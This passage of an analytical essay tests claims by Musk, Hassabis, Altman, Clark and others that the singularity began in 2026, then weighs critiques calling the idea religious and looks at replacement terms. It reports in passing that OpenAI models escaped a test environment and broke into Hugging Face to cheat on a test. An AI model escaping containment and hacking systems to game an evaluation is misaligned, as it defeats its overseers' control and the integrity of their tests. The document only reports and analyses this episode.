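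Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was more careful. He closed Google's annual I/O conference on 19 May by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". Albergotti (2026) reports in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* that the line was deliberate and that Hassabis and his colleagues had debated it. At an event described by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he said that in ten years people would realise they had been in the foothills. He also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

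Hassabis places us in the foothills, before the mountain, so he does not claim that anything superhuman exists yet. This caution makes his statement very hard to refute, because foothills can go on for a long way. He gives a time when people will look back without saying what they should look for. A tenfold Industrial Revolution would be a usable test if he meant it as one, but he was describing AGI rather than the singularity.

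Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, gave the most exact date. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, Patrick Collison tells an audience that they had opened the previous day by proclaiming it "day 119 of the singularity". He was counting from 1 January, so that day was 29 April. The proclamation was probably half a joke, but he has also made the point seriously. In a remark reproduced in CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*, he said there was a "reasonable chance" that people would look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the first quarter of the singularity. His evidence was that more businesses had joined Stripe in 2025 than in earlier years, and that on average they were doing better.

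Stripe can measure this very accurately, but it is evidence of a boom among new businesses. Cheap credit might produce the same figures without any advance in AI. The improvement he describes happened in 2025, but he dates the start of the singularity to 2026.

The most widely reported announcement came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on the *Relentless* podcast, released on 25 July. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to cheat on the test.

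News organisations explained his sentence in different ways. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) describes the singularity as a threshold at which AI can improve itself and set off progress that may be difficult to control. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, describes it as AI surpassing humans. The Indian Express reports that he announced an era of superintelligence but also said that AI has followed an exponential curve with no single tipping point. A machine might surpass people and still be unable to design a better one, so these reports described different events to their readers while explaining the same seven words. This is the best evidence in the episode that people can seem to agree about the singularity when they do not.

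People who disagreed with Altman also had to supply a meaning. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, which had not happened. None of the three main claims includes either requirement. Good's machine could start an intelligence explosion by designing its successor at people's request.

Riemer and Peter (2026), writing for the University of Sydney in *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, deny that the word is vague. They write that it "has a precise meaning", which they take from Vinge. Machine intelligence exceeds ours and improves itself so rapidly that we can no longer predict or control it. They argue that today's AI does neither. A model's internal settings don't change after training, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so, and people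 still have to start every new round of improvement. They also argue, much as Kevin Kelly did, that humans and machines don't share a single scale of intelligence, so it makes no sense to ask which is ahead. But if "exceeds human intelligence" makes no sense, a definition that includes it can hardly be precise. The fixed settings also matter less than Riemer and Peter suggest, because Vinge expected intelligent entities to create more intelligent ones, and a model could help to do that without changing itself.

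Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the fullest case on 17 October, in the Per Jacobsson lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) describes the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress, so that people struggle to keep up. He says 2026 has brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

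The table compares what each speaker described with the three main claims. "Untestable" means that the speaker said nothing definite enough to check.

| Speaker | Accelerating change | Event horizon claim | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, January | Satisfies the core form, if AI is growing as he says | Fails; by his own dates, no superhuman mind existed yet | Fails; he credits algorithms, chips and data, not AI designers |
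| Hassabis, May | Untestable; he gives no measure of the speed-up so far | Untestable; near, but with no sign to look for | Untestable, for the same reason |
| The Collisons, April | Untestable; business growth does not measure technology | Fails; their evidence includes no superhuman mind | Fails; their evidence includes no loop |
| Altman, July | Satisfies the core form, if the curve is exponential | Strong form fails, since he has forecast the 2030s; core form untestable | Untestable; he does not say what AI now does to improve itself |
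| Clark, October | Satisfies the core form for software; for science as a whole it is a forecast | Fails so far; he describes no mind beyond the best humans in general | Fails so far; AI only contributes to its own development |

The announcements best support the claim of accelerating change, but that claim is the least able to justify saying that the singularity has begun. If technology has been speeding up for centuries, the acceleration did not start in 2026. The year would be special if it brought a mind beyond ours, or AI systems that design better successors with large gains in a short time, but the speakers either fall short of showing this or say too little about it.

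### Altman's event horizon and his dated forecasts

Altman had made much the same announcement a year earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay that begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He predicts that systems that can reach novel insights will likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world may arrive in 2027. He expects intelligence and energy to become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, although people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

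If the event horizon is Vinge's barrier to prediction, all of these dates lie beyond it. Altman does become less definite about later dates, and says of 2035 that it is hard even to imagine what we will have discovered. That is compatible with Vinge's mildest version, in which the future is only less predictable than before. But an event horizon isn't needed to explain why he is less sure about later dates, since weather forecasters are also less sure about next week than about tomorrow.

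Altman's forecast for 2026 has held up rather well. In September, Klainerman reports, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. If the proof is correct, Altman made an accurate prediction fifteen months past his own horizon. He was forecasting his own industry over a short period, so this is weak evidence about how far ahead anyone can predict, but it counts against an absolute barrier to prediction.

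Altman may have meant something else by "event horizon". Fortune (2025) took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Klainerman interprets it as a system capable of improving itself autonomously, and doubts that any system has reached that point. Altman's essay supports this doubt. It distinguishes using today's tools to build better AI from an AI system updating its own code autonomously, and calls the former "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Reading the event horizon as the start of this slow process fits the dated forecasts, because such a start need not make the next ten years unpredictable. But it would be a modest event for such a dramatic phrase, since researchers had been using computers to design better computers for decades.

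Musk's point of no return would fit the forecasts even better, because a change can be both irreversible and entirely predictable. It also suits the title of Altman's essay. A traveller falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, and Altman remarks that the approach to superintelligence has been "much less weird than it seems like it should be". But he gives no argument that the change is irreversible. He mentions a growing cycle of investment in data centres, which shows only that stopping would be expensive, and investors have abandoned expensive projects before.

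Near the end, Altman says that exponential progress always looks vertical when we look forward and flat when we look back, although it is "one smooth curve". This passage is the hardest to reconcile with an event horizon. If progress always looks that way, someone could have announced the event horizon in 1960 with as much justification. Kevin Kelly made the same objection to Kurzweil, and Altman more or less states it himself without drawing the conclusion.

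### Marcus checks one definition after another

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, replied soon after Altman's podcast came out. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he complained that none of the executives had defined the word and that, as far as he knew, nobody but him had asked them to. He then tried several definitions himself.

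If the singularity means growth beyond human control, he answers that we can still switch the systems off, and that mainly greed stops us. He argues that OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which resulted from a test launched by a person at the company. If it means Kurzweil's merger through brain implants, that has clearly not happened. If it means we can no longer see into the future, he doesn't think we are there yet either, though he offers little evidence beyond someone else's post.

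Marcus spends longest on Good's ultraintelligent machine. He had earlier made a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current AI can do at most two of them. He therefore calls the idea that we have reached Good's machine "laughable", but allows that superintelligence could come someday, most likely not this decade.

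His argument about control is weaker than he makes it sound, because a switch gives people less control if greed reliably stops them from using it. The check against Good's definition is much stronger, because a single machine would refute him and nobody has produced one.

Marcus showed that AI falls short of both Good's definition and Kurzweil's, so the word isn't too vague for evidence to count against it. The charge of vagueness applies better to announcements that are hard to test because they don't define the word. Musk and Altman can still retreat to accelerating change, their strongest claim, because Marcus doesn't test it. He calls Hassabis's "foothills" the safer word, which is true partly because it commits Hassabis to so little.

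Marcus suspects that outlandish claims are part of a chief executive's job. The timing gives him some support. LaPresse reports that Musk's January remarks accompanied the close of a $20 billion funding round for his company xAI, and Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when Clark spoke in Bangkok. Speakers with an interest in being believed have a reason to prefer claims that investors can never show to be wrong, though such claims may still be true.

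### Whether a speaker can make the word precise

Defenders of the word can reply that a speaker is free to define it. People argue about whether a country is in recession, but if an economist defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output, anyone can check the figures. The economist must then keep to that definition and give evidence that it has been met. Clark keeps to a definition better than anyone else in the table.

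His definition concerns the pace of science and technology as a whole. It describes accelerating change caused by AI, and is closer to the 1989 usage in *Analog* than to Vinge's. It doesn't depend on ranking minds on a single scale, so Riemer and Peter's objection about ladders does not apply. It could also turn out to be false. Clark points out that research productivity has been falling for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. If his singularity has begun, productivity should start rising in several fields. Thorstad's count of new drugs per billion dollars of research would be a good measure to check, because it would include the cost of the AI systems.

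Clark soon departs from the definition. He quotes Vinge's line that "our models must be discarded", which belongs to the event horizon claim, and titles the lecture "Inside the Event Horizon". He then discusses an economic model. According to Asianet Newsable, Anthropic's economists worked out a "singularity-esque" scenario in which US output rises from about $30.8 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That is a little over 9% growth a year, close to the 10% Christiano gave as the lower end of what people might call a singularity. The number is definite, but Clark presents it as an extreme scenario, so he would not be wrong if growth stayed at 3%.

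Clark's announcement also raises a problem of timing. He says that the singularity is here, and that its most important implication is that science will speed up in the coming years. If the singularity is a drastic increase in the pace of science, then it has not happened yet. Clark could reply that only its cause has arrived, or its "early stages", as he puts it in his introduction to the published text. Both claims are reasonable, but they are closer to Hassabis's remark about foothills than to "The singularity is here."

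His evidence supports this weaker reading. Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI can increasingly operate laboratory equipment. These examples show AI taking part in discovery across several fields, which is impressive and fairly new, but they don't show that science as a whole is moving faster. Researchers who produce ten times as much code don't necessarily make ten times as much progress, and a drug that AI designed in a month still has to go through trials. Clark himself calls the scientific results "first signs" that AI systems "may be capable" of frontier science, which is far from convincing evidence that a new age has begun.

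TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"*, a Polish report on the lecture, replaces even the definition Clark did give, describing the singularity as the moment when AI starts to exceed our ability to control it. It also reports him as saying that AI remains under human control, which under TVN24's definition would contradict his announcement of the singularity.

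That autumn, the newsletter Telling the Future needed no definition of the singularity because it left open whether we are approaching one. It warned that large numbers of capable AI agents are already dangerous, and that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face might have compromised the banking system. People can dispute that warning and investigate it by testing how well banks withstand such an attack.

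## The charge that the idea is a religious myth

Ramez Naam disliked the word "singularity" partly for its almost religious tone. Other critics think the tone shows that the idea itself is religious. In a 2008 article, the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and said that scientists and engineers should work on problems such as poverty and climate change instead.

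These critics usually claim that the singularity resembles religious stories about the end of the world, that the resemblance explains why people believe in it, and that the idea is therefore false or not worth discussing. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the other two. The biblical flood story resembles an older Babylonian one, which is good evidence about where its writers got it, but we would need physical evidence from a particular valley to know whether it flooded.

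### The rapture for nerds

Horgan quotes a description of the singularity as "the rapture for nerds", which he credits to the Scottish science fiction writer Ken MacLeod. The phrase appears in MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*. The joke refers to a belief, common among American evangelicals, that Jesus will lift the faithful up to heaven and leave everyone else behind. Horgan's article appeared in an IEEE Spectrum special issue on the singularity, and the issue's introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, has the same joke in its title.

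Comparing the singularity to the Rapture is funny but inaccurate, because the Rapture takes only believers. Hans Moravec imagines future machines reviving the dead in large numbers, and the physicist Frank Tipler thinks they could revive everyone who has ever lived, which would include sceptics. Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* is closer to the Rapture, because nearly everyone vanishes and a few people remain, but faith doesn't determine who stays.

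### How far the resemblance goes

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has made a much more careful comparison. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three main elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end times: alienation from the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) finds the same elements in the books of Moravec and Kurzweil. In texts such as Revelation and 4 Ezra, good people suffer because evil is powerful, until God defeats it and gives them glorified bodies in a new kingdom. Moravec and Kurzweil see the body itself as the problem, because we learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades. They predict that technology will soon let us copy our minds into machines and live on as software.

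The philosopher Diane Proudfoot calls this outlook "techno-supernaturalism". In *Software Immortals*, Proudfoot (2012) compares it with the writings of Moses Maimonides, the twelfth-century rabbi, who described the world to come as one of souls without bodies. Kurzweil predicts that software people will live on the web and project a body whenever they want one. He also expects intelligence to spread through the matter of the universe until the universe wakes up, which he says is "about as close to God as I can imagine". Proudfoot remarks that humans create God in this account, which reverses the traditional order.

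The idea also has a counterpart to divine judgement in Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which an all-powerful, otherwise benign superintelligence punishes people who did not help to bring it about. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, note that the anthropologist Beth Singler has compared it to Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should believe in God because the possible reward far outweighs what we would give up by believing.

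Some believers also claim to know the date. Kurzweil gives 2045, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel wrote in 2007 that a coordinated effort could bring the singularity by about 2016. Moravec moved his date for human-level machines back by some thirty years. The followers of the American preacher William Miller also moved a date in 1844, settling on 22 October after an earlier deadline for Christ's return had passed. But honest forecasters also revise their dates when they learn something new, so we need to know why Moravec changed his before we can count it as a parallel.

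The resemblance to religious myth is weakest in versions of the story where nobody is rescued. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, describes both the dream of escaping the body and the "doomer scenario", in which a superintelligence outwits humanity and destroys everyone. The second story keeps the break in history but has no new kingdom, no better bodies and no victory over death. If people who warn of extinction need a biblical model, Jonah suits them better than Revelation, because he announced the destruction of Nineveh and the city survived by changing its ways.

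Believers in the singularity can differ widely, and Yudkowsky's answers in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* fit the religious pattern badly. Horgan asked him how his vision differed from Kurzweil's, whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg, and whether he had a chance at immortality.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic texts | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky |
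|---|---|---|---|
| A coming break in history | Yes, when God defeats evil | Yes | Yes, if AI becomes able to improve itself strongly |
| Transformed bodies | Yes, glorified ones | Yes, through implants and then software | No; he says he does not want to be a cyborg |
| Victory over death | Yes | Yes | Very long lives perhaps; literal immortality "seems hard" |
| A known date | Soon | 2045 | None; he says no graph can supply one |
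| A happy ending by default | Yes, for the righteous | Largely | No; a good outcome will take hard work |

The charge therefore fits Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines fairly well, but it fits the intelligence explosion poorly. None of the three main claims in this debate involves anyone living forever, so showing that digital immortality is a disguised religious hope would not address whether machines could design better machines.

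### Why people believe it

Geraci argues that the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds not only resembles pervasive Jewish and Christian ideas about the end times but results from them. His main evidence is a contrast with Japan. In Shinto, sacred power exists in natural and manufactured objects as well as in people and gods, and Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed new robots in the early days of industrial robotics. The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature. According to Geraci, the Japanese welcomed robots into public life without needing a story in which people escape into machines.

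The comparison between Japan and the United States makes it plausible that religion affects how people receive a technology. But it is weak evidence that religion explains the difference between them, because the countries differ in many other ways and two are too few to separate religion from the rest. Geraci also concedes that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would wish to upload their minds. People who have never read Revelation fear death too, so that fear could have produced both the Christian story and the singularity story without either causing the other. A record of someone passing the idea on would be better evidence. Fisher and Severini mention a direct link between the singularity's believers and the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, but only as a possibility.

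The idea is compared to a religion partly because its believers formed a movement. In 1991 Mark Plus, a member of the Extropian circle, defined a "singularitarian" as someone who believes the concept of a singularity. The word later came to mean an activist who tries to bring the event about. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000), Yudkowsky described the singularity as possible, beneficial and something to work towards, and insisted that it was secular and not mystical. That year he also co-founded the Singularity Institute, now MIRI. At first he wanted to speed the event up, but within months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent, and he turned to the problem of making it so. Kurzweil's definition of a singularitarian sounds more like a description of a convert than of an activist. He uses the word for someone who understands the singularity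 and has reflected on what it means for his or her own life.

The institute's annual Singularity Summits resembled academic conferences more than religious services. The first, at Stanford in 2006, included a talk by Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who doubts Kurzweil's forecasts. Singularity University, which later took over the Summit, used Kurzweil's books as textbooks. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in its first graduate programme. Geraci reports that a writer for *Popular Science* visited and rejected the idea that the participants were "cultish".

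Whether the movement counts as a religion depends heavily on the definition. CTNS, a centre for theology and the natural sciences, quotes the theologian William Grassie, who calls it "a kind of secular religion". Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human with respect to the superhuman and the subhuman. Transhumanist groups clearly fit this definition, but it is broad enough to include a philosophy seminar that compared people with chimpanzees and angels. Chidester uses the term "authentic fake" for a fraudulent practice that does real religious work, such as giving people community and purpose. Singler is warier of such labels. When someone at a Christian festival in 2024 asked her whether AI would lead to fake religions, she questioned the word "fake".

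Kurzweil has the clearest personal motive for believing in the Singularity. The Christian Century calls him perhaps the best known of the "techno-immortalists". He regards death as a tragedy that technology will soon postpone indefinitely, and he has talked of using AI to re-create his dead father. He was born in 1948, so he will turn 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. He may never have to die if he is right about those dates and stays healthy, but he almost certainly will if they are thirty years too early.

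That is a good reason to suspect the dates, but it doesn't show how he reached them. He could have arrived at 2045 by extending a curve of computing costs, even though it is also about the latest date that someone hoping to survive would want. The motive also explains other believers less well, because their views offer less comfort. Chalmers defends the argument for an intelligence explosion but allows that its first step could take centuries. Yudkowsky thinks it is false that people are on course for a wonderful future.

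### From the origin of a belief to its truth

Horgan had called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts us from climate change, war and inequality, and he asked Yudkowsky why this was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Whether self-improving AI leads to an intelligence explosion or fizzles out depends on facts about algorithms, not on the daydreams of the people who predict an explosion.

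Yudkowsky's reasoning is about how much a piece of evidence should change our beliefs. Some people will be escapists whether or not an intelligence explosion is possible. Suppose 60% of believers would be escapists if it were possible and 70% if it were not. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that it is possible, and then learns that a believer picked at random is an escapist, should lower that estimate to about 46%. We don't know the real percentages, but unless they are far apart, learning this should change the estimate very little.

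Critics can fairly reply that a strong wish to believe something is a reason to demand better evidence for it. When a drug company tests its own drug, regulators ask to see the data, without assuming that the drug is useless. Such a wish matters most when we have to rely on a person's judgement. Bostrom, for example, based his expectations about superintelligence on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini point out that about 68% of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who created the polls, and that only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied. People who think human-level AI is a silly topic were probably less likely to take part. We should discount such a survey, but anyone can still check the arguments, whatever the people making them hope for.

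The same standard applies to critics. Someone who has spent years working on climate change may want the singularity to be nonsense, because otherwise it would compete with their work for money and attention.

Even a false idea can be worth discussing. Geraci thinks the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they affect public debate and policy. Kurzweil spoke in Congress in favour of a nanotechnology programme, and a 2007 report by its Joint Economic Committee discussed the singularity. If an idea influences how governments spend money, the charge that it is a myth is a reason to examine it in public.

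### Two critics who add an argument

Proudfoot also compares the singularity with religion, and she examines the theory that digital immortality depends on, which Kurzweil calls patternism. According to this theory, a person is a pattern of information, like a computer file, and survives wherever the pattern does. Suppose that a hospital scans Anna's brain as she dies and starts two perfect copies, one in Oslo and one in Lima. If having Anna's pattern makes the Oslo copy Anna, it makes the Lima copy Anna too. Both copies are then the same person, who is in two cities at once and may be asleep in one and awake in the other. If neither copy is Anna, she has died even though her pattern survives.

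Moravec accepts that both copies are Anna at first and says that they gradually become different people as their experiences diverge. This doesn't remove the contradiction, because if each later person is still the same person as her earlier self, the two are still the same person as each other. Proudfoot considers a way out in which "this copy is Anna" is only partly true, but doubts that anyone wanted to survive only in that sense. Kurzweil concedes that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, yet he keeps the theory. Proudfoot compares this to faith, which Voltaire defined as believing what appears to our understanding to be false. The comparison is a little harsh, since philosophers often keep a theory that has an unsolved problem, and she allows that this problem may have a solution.

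Her objection would be just as strong if no religion had ever promised eternal life. It also applies only to survival by copying, and a superintelligence could exist even if nobody could ever move into a computer. Proudfoot says in a note to the chapter that her discussion of how people manage their fear of death does not falsify the singularity hypothesis.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo, who devised the idea of the smart contract, wrote a blog post in 2011 about friends who were caught up in the movement. He calls "the Singularity" incoherent and "basically a religious idea", and suspects that it is also useful for selling AI research to investors who like risky bets. But he agrees that computers can help to improve computers, and that the resulting growth could be exponential or faster for a time.

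Szabo argues that growth must eventually slow because computation needs matter. Even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of the time, so in ten times as long it reaches a thousand times as much space, while anything that doubles regularly soon needs far more. This is correct, but the limit is so distant that an enormous intelligence explosion could happen first. Szabo also objects to the event horizon claim. He argues that if a singularity is a point beyond which we can't predict, then the stock market is a rolling singularity, and an unpredictable future is nothing new. This objection works against the loose version of the claim, but not against Vinge's, which is about minds greater than ours.

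Szabo's most original argument is economic. Modern economies depend on extreme specialisation, and computers have taken over human thinking one piece at a time, starting with arithmetic and moving on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each piece had its own period of rapid growth. He expected specialised machines to beat any general intelligence in the market, and thought it would be "very far from a close contest". He added that human knowledge such as Wikipedia was nearly meaningless to a computer, and that machine learning worked only where programmers could simulate the world accurately, as they can with electronic circuits.

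These arguments were reasonable in 2011, but some have held up better than others. Today's language models learned much of what they can do from the kind of text that Szabo thought meaningless to machines, and one model can write software, translate a contract and work on a mathematical proof. His point about simulation has held up better. An AI system can test a program in seconds, but it can't test a drug that way without a model of the human body that nobody has. Deleting the word "religious" from his post wouldn't weaken these arguments, which suggests that the word added little to them.

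### The singularity as the answer to everything

Naam also made the charge of magical reasoning, which is separate from the charge of religion. Magical reasoning about the singularity means treating "a superintelligence will do it" as an explanation of how something will happen. An atheist with no interest in immortality can make this mistake, even about an everyday problem such as traffic jams.

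Geraci gives several examples of the habit. Kurzweil believes that information technology can solve the world's major problems. William Sims Bainbridge, a programme director at the US National Science Foundation, implied that technology would eventually offer immortality and freedom from fear and confusion. Others argue that our main ethical and practical dilemmas will disappear. Some critics consider this view dangerous because it draws attention away from present problems.

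Such hopes are not absurd, since a more intelligent researcher might well find a malaria vaccine sooner. But a forecast of the end of malaria also has to account for trials, factories and roads to remote villages. Poverty and war are even harder problems because people disagree about what they want, and a machine that found the best policy would still have to get them to adopt it.

The clearest case is Moravec's plan for reviving the dead, in which he expects future minds to reconstruct past people from the enormous number of clues they left behind. Proudfoot replies that the clues will fit an indefinite number of pasts. If someone burned a letter in 1850 and nobody recorded its contents, many different letters would have left much the same ash. A superintelligence could list the possibilities, but it couldn't recover information that no longer exists. It also isn't obvious why it would want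 to revive the dead. Tipler thinks such machines would honour us as their ultimate parents, but Proudfoot objects that they may feel no more obligation to us than we feel to millipedes.

Pessimists can reason magically too. Thelot calls the superintelligence of the doomer scenario "quasi-magical" because it gets its way through deception, force or persuasion, whichever the story requires. The remedy in both cases is to ask for the steps. Engineers can check, for example, a claim that an AI system could take over a power grid by exploiting a particular flaw in the grid's software.

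### How AI came to seem inevitable

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, examine a less overt kind of faith. They divide people who expect AI to transform society into a strong camp, which thinks the change is inevitable, and a weak camp, which thinks it is only likely. They trace the strong position to Vinge's 1983 column, which treated the singularity as more certain than the process that would produce it. Kurzweil then proposed a law that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but a new one takes over, and the succession adds up to steady exponential growth. He extends this pattern back to the Big Bang and calls the singularity our destiny.

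Later writers dropped the cosmic story but still treated the change as certain. In a 2021 essay, Altman described a technological future that was both "unimaginably great" and "unstoppable". In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, attributes the coming change sometimes to costs and incentives and sometimes to the nature of technology itself. Fisher and Severini complain that this turns technology into a giant living out its own fate.

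They argue that anyone who says human-level AI is coming must defend three assumptions: that intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, that patterns from the distant past will continue, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. If each assumption independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 51%. Calling human-level AI inevitable requires certainty about all three, which they say takes "a sort of faith in technology". They do not claim that a less certain prediction is illegitimate.

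This is a fair criticism of the word "inevitable", but some believers don't need to defend everything on the list. An intelligence explosion does not require technology in general to keep growing exponentially, as Muehlhauser's version of the argument shows. The sceptics also need to defend their curves. Fisher and Severini recall that Theodore Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use in 2005 and expected use to level off at about 72%, but the American figure is now around 92%.

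Fisher and Severini's most useful point is that a company or government that thinks human-level AI is certain to arrive has a strong reason to build it first, as the cadets at West Point recognised. They conclude that if such AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. This differs from the Second Coming, which believers cannot bring forward by raising money. But belief can only lead people to fund the attempt and cannot ensure that it succeeds, just as kings supported alchemists for centuries without getting any gold.

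## Replacement terms and the case for keeping the old one

Some of the people who took the intelligence explosion most seriously stopped calling it the singularity long before the announcements of 2026. Critics had called the word vague, religious and mathematically wrong, but people didn't always give it up for those reasons.

### Who dropped the word

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013. Singularity University had taken over its annual summit the month before, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two. MIRI (2013) chose the new name with the help of market research, in which researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute wanted a more general name and did not complain that "singularity" was vague. It told anyone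 worried that the new name hardly described its work that this was "a feature, not a bug".

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director at the time, also renamed his online book from "Facing the Singularity" to *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013), but its subject stayed the same. The preface, *My Own Story*, still calls the arrival of machines that surpass human ability the "Singularity", and says this event does not depend on Kurzweil's accelerating change. A year earlier, Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had offered "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for the same chain of events.

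A reader called Dannil thought the new title was a "political" move to distance MIRI from the hype. That is only a guess, but the book did stand to gain from that distance. Muehlhauser describes in the preface how he lost his Christian faith, and a reader on the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page* worried that people would think he had replaced one religion with another.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives the clearest reasons for replacing the word. He writes that people have used "singularity" confusedly in many different senses, and that it has acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Since most of these senses and connotations are irrelevant to his argument, he prefers "more precise terminology", mainly "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

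The change helps Bostrom keep his argument separate from forecasts of economic growth. He repeats Hanson's estimates of how fast the world economy grew in its hunting, farming and industrial eras, and notes that another step of similar size would make it double about every two weeks. He adds that people who find this extrapolation persuasive may be unable to imagine such growth without minds much faster than ours, but says that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously does not depend on it. If he had called both the growth and the machines "the singularity", a reader who distrusted the extrapolation might have thought that the whole book rested on it.

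The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton, who had published one of Vinge's novels in electronic form, argues in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (Templeton, 2004) that the word is wrong for people who know its mathematical meaning and meaningless to everyone else. He expects the change to be continuous. Nobody can point to the second when language capable of Shakespeare arose, and he thinks people living after a singularity might not be able to date it either.

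Ten years later, Dvorsky and Naam agreed to retire the word. AISafety.info's *What are the differences between a singularity* reports that people who work on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals we intend) no longer use it much.

Of these reasons, the clash of brands is the least relevant to anyone else. Bostrom's complaint applies to any author who wants to make only one of the claims.

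### What the replacements name

No single term took over, partly because people had used "singularity" to talk about different things. The main candidates compare as follows:

| Term | What it names | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | A process, though some writers use it for an event | What the world is like afterwards |
| Takeoff | The transition to superintelligence, and especially its speed | The cause |
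| Recursive self-improvement | A process | How large the gains are and where they end |
| AGI | A level of ability, roughly human | Anything beyond that level |
| Powerful AI | A level of ability, defined by a list | Whether AI improves AI |
| Superintelligence | A level of ability far above ours | How it comes about and how fast |

Even "intelligence explosion", which Good introduced by describing the loop, is used in more than one sense. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines it as an event in which an AI rapidly improves from a "relatively modest" level to a superhuman one, and says only that people usually imagine recursive self-improvement as the cause. If engineers found a much better way to train an AI and raised it from modest to superhuman ability within a month, without any help from the AI itself, the event could fit the glossary's definition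 but not Good's.

Other people use "intelligence explosion" more narrowly than Good did, to mean a sudden jump that an AI causes by improving itself. AISafety.info reports that Paul Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff, which would be a contradiction under the narrower definition.

The image of an explosion also puts some people off. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI*, a post addressed to people who fear that AI will kill everyone, recommends "sudden capabilities increase" because many find the older term silly. The new phrase is less dramatic, but it leaves out the idea of a feedback loop, which was the useful part of the older term.

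Templeton himself proposed "the Takeoff" in *Better word than "singularity" - "The Takeoff"* (Templeton, 2008). Most people know what a takeoff is, and specialists were already talking about hard and soft takeoffs. He rejected "the Spike", suggested by the writer Damien Broderick, because a spike comes down again. He rejected "paradigm shift" because marketers had come to use it for "A minor new release of our product." One reader found "takeoff" too bland, and Templeton conceded that it might not be strong enough.

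"Takeoff" is most useful for asking how fast the change will be, but it can mislead even there. AISafety.info distinguishes hard from soft takeoffs, fast from slow ones, and continuous from discontinuous ones. Suppose the world economy takes eight years to double, then four, two and one, and finally six months. One person may call this a slow takeoff because growth never jumped, while another may call it fast because the last doubling took only six months. Christiano's "slow takeoff" is of this kind, since it leads to hyperbolic growth. The term also doesn't specify what causes the change. Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary work by human engineers might produce large leaps in ability before AI systems start improving themselves.

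"Recursive self-improvement" names the cause, but people use it for loops of any strength. Ord deliberately applies it to everything from research done almost entirely by humans to research done mostly by AI. That suits a paper about the whole range, but in press releases it would allow one laboratory to announce recursive self-improvement when AI did 2% of its research and another to do so at 90%. The *Language and My Frustration* post takes the term to mean only compounding improvement, and notes that language, culture and technology have been compounding for a very long time.

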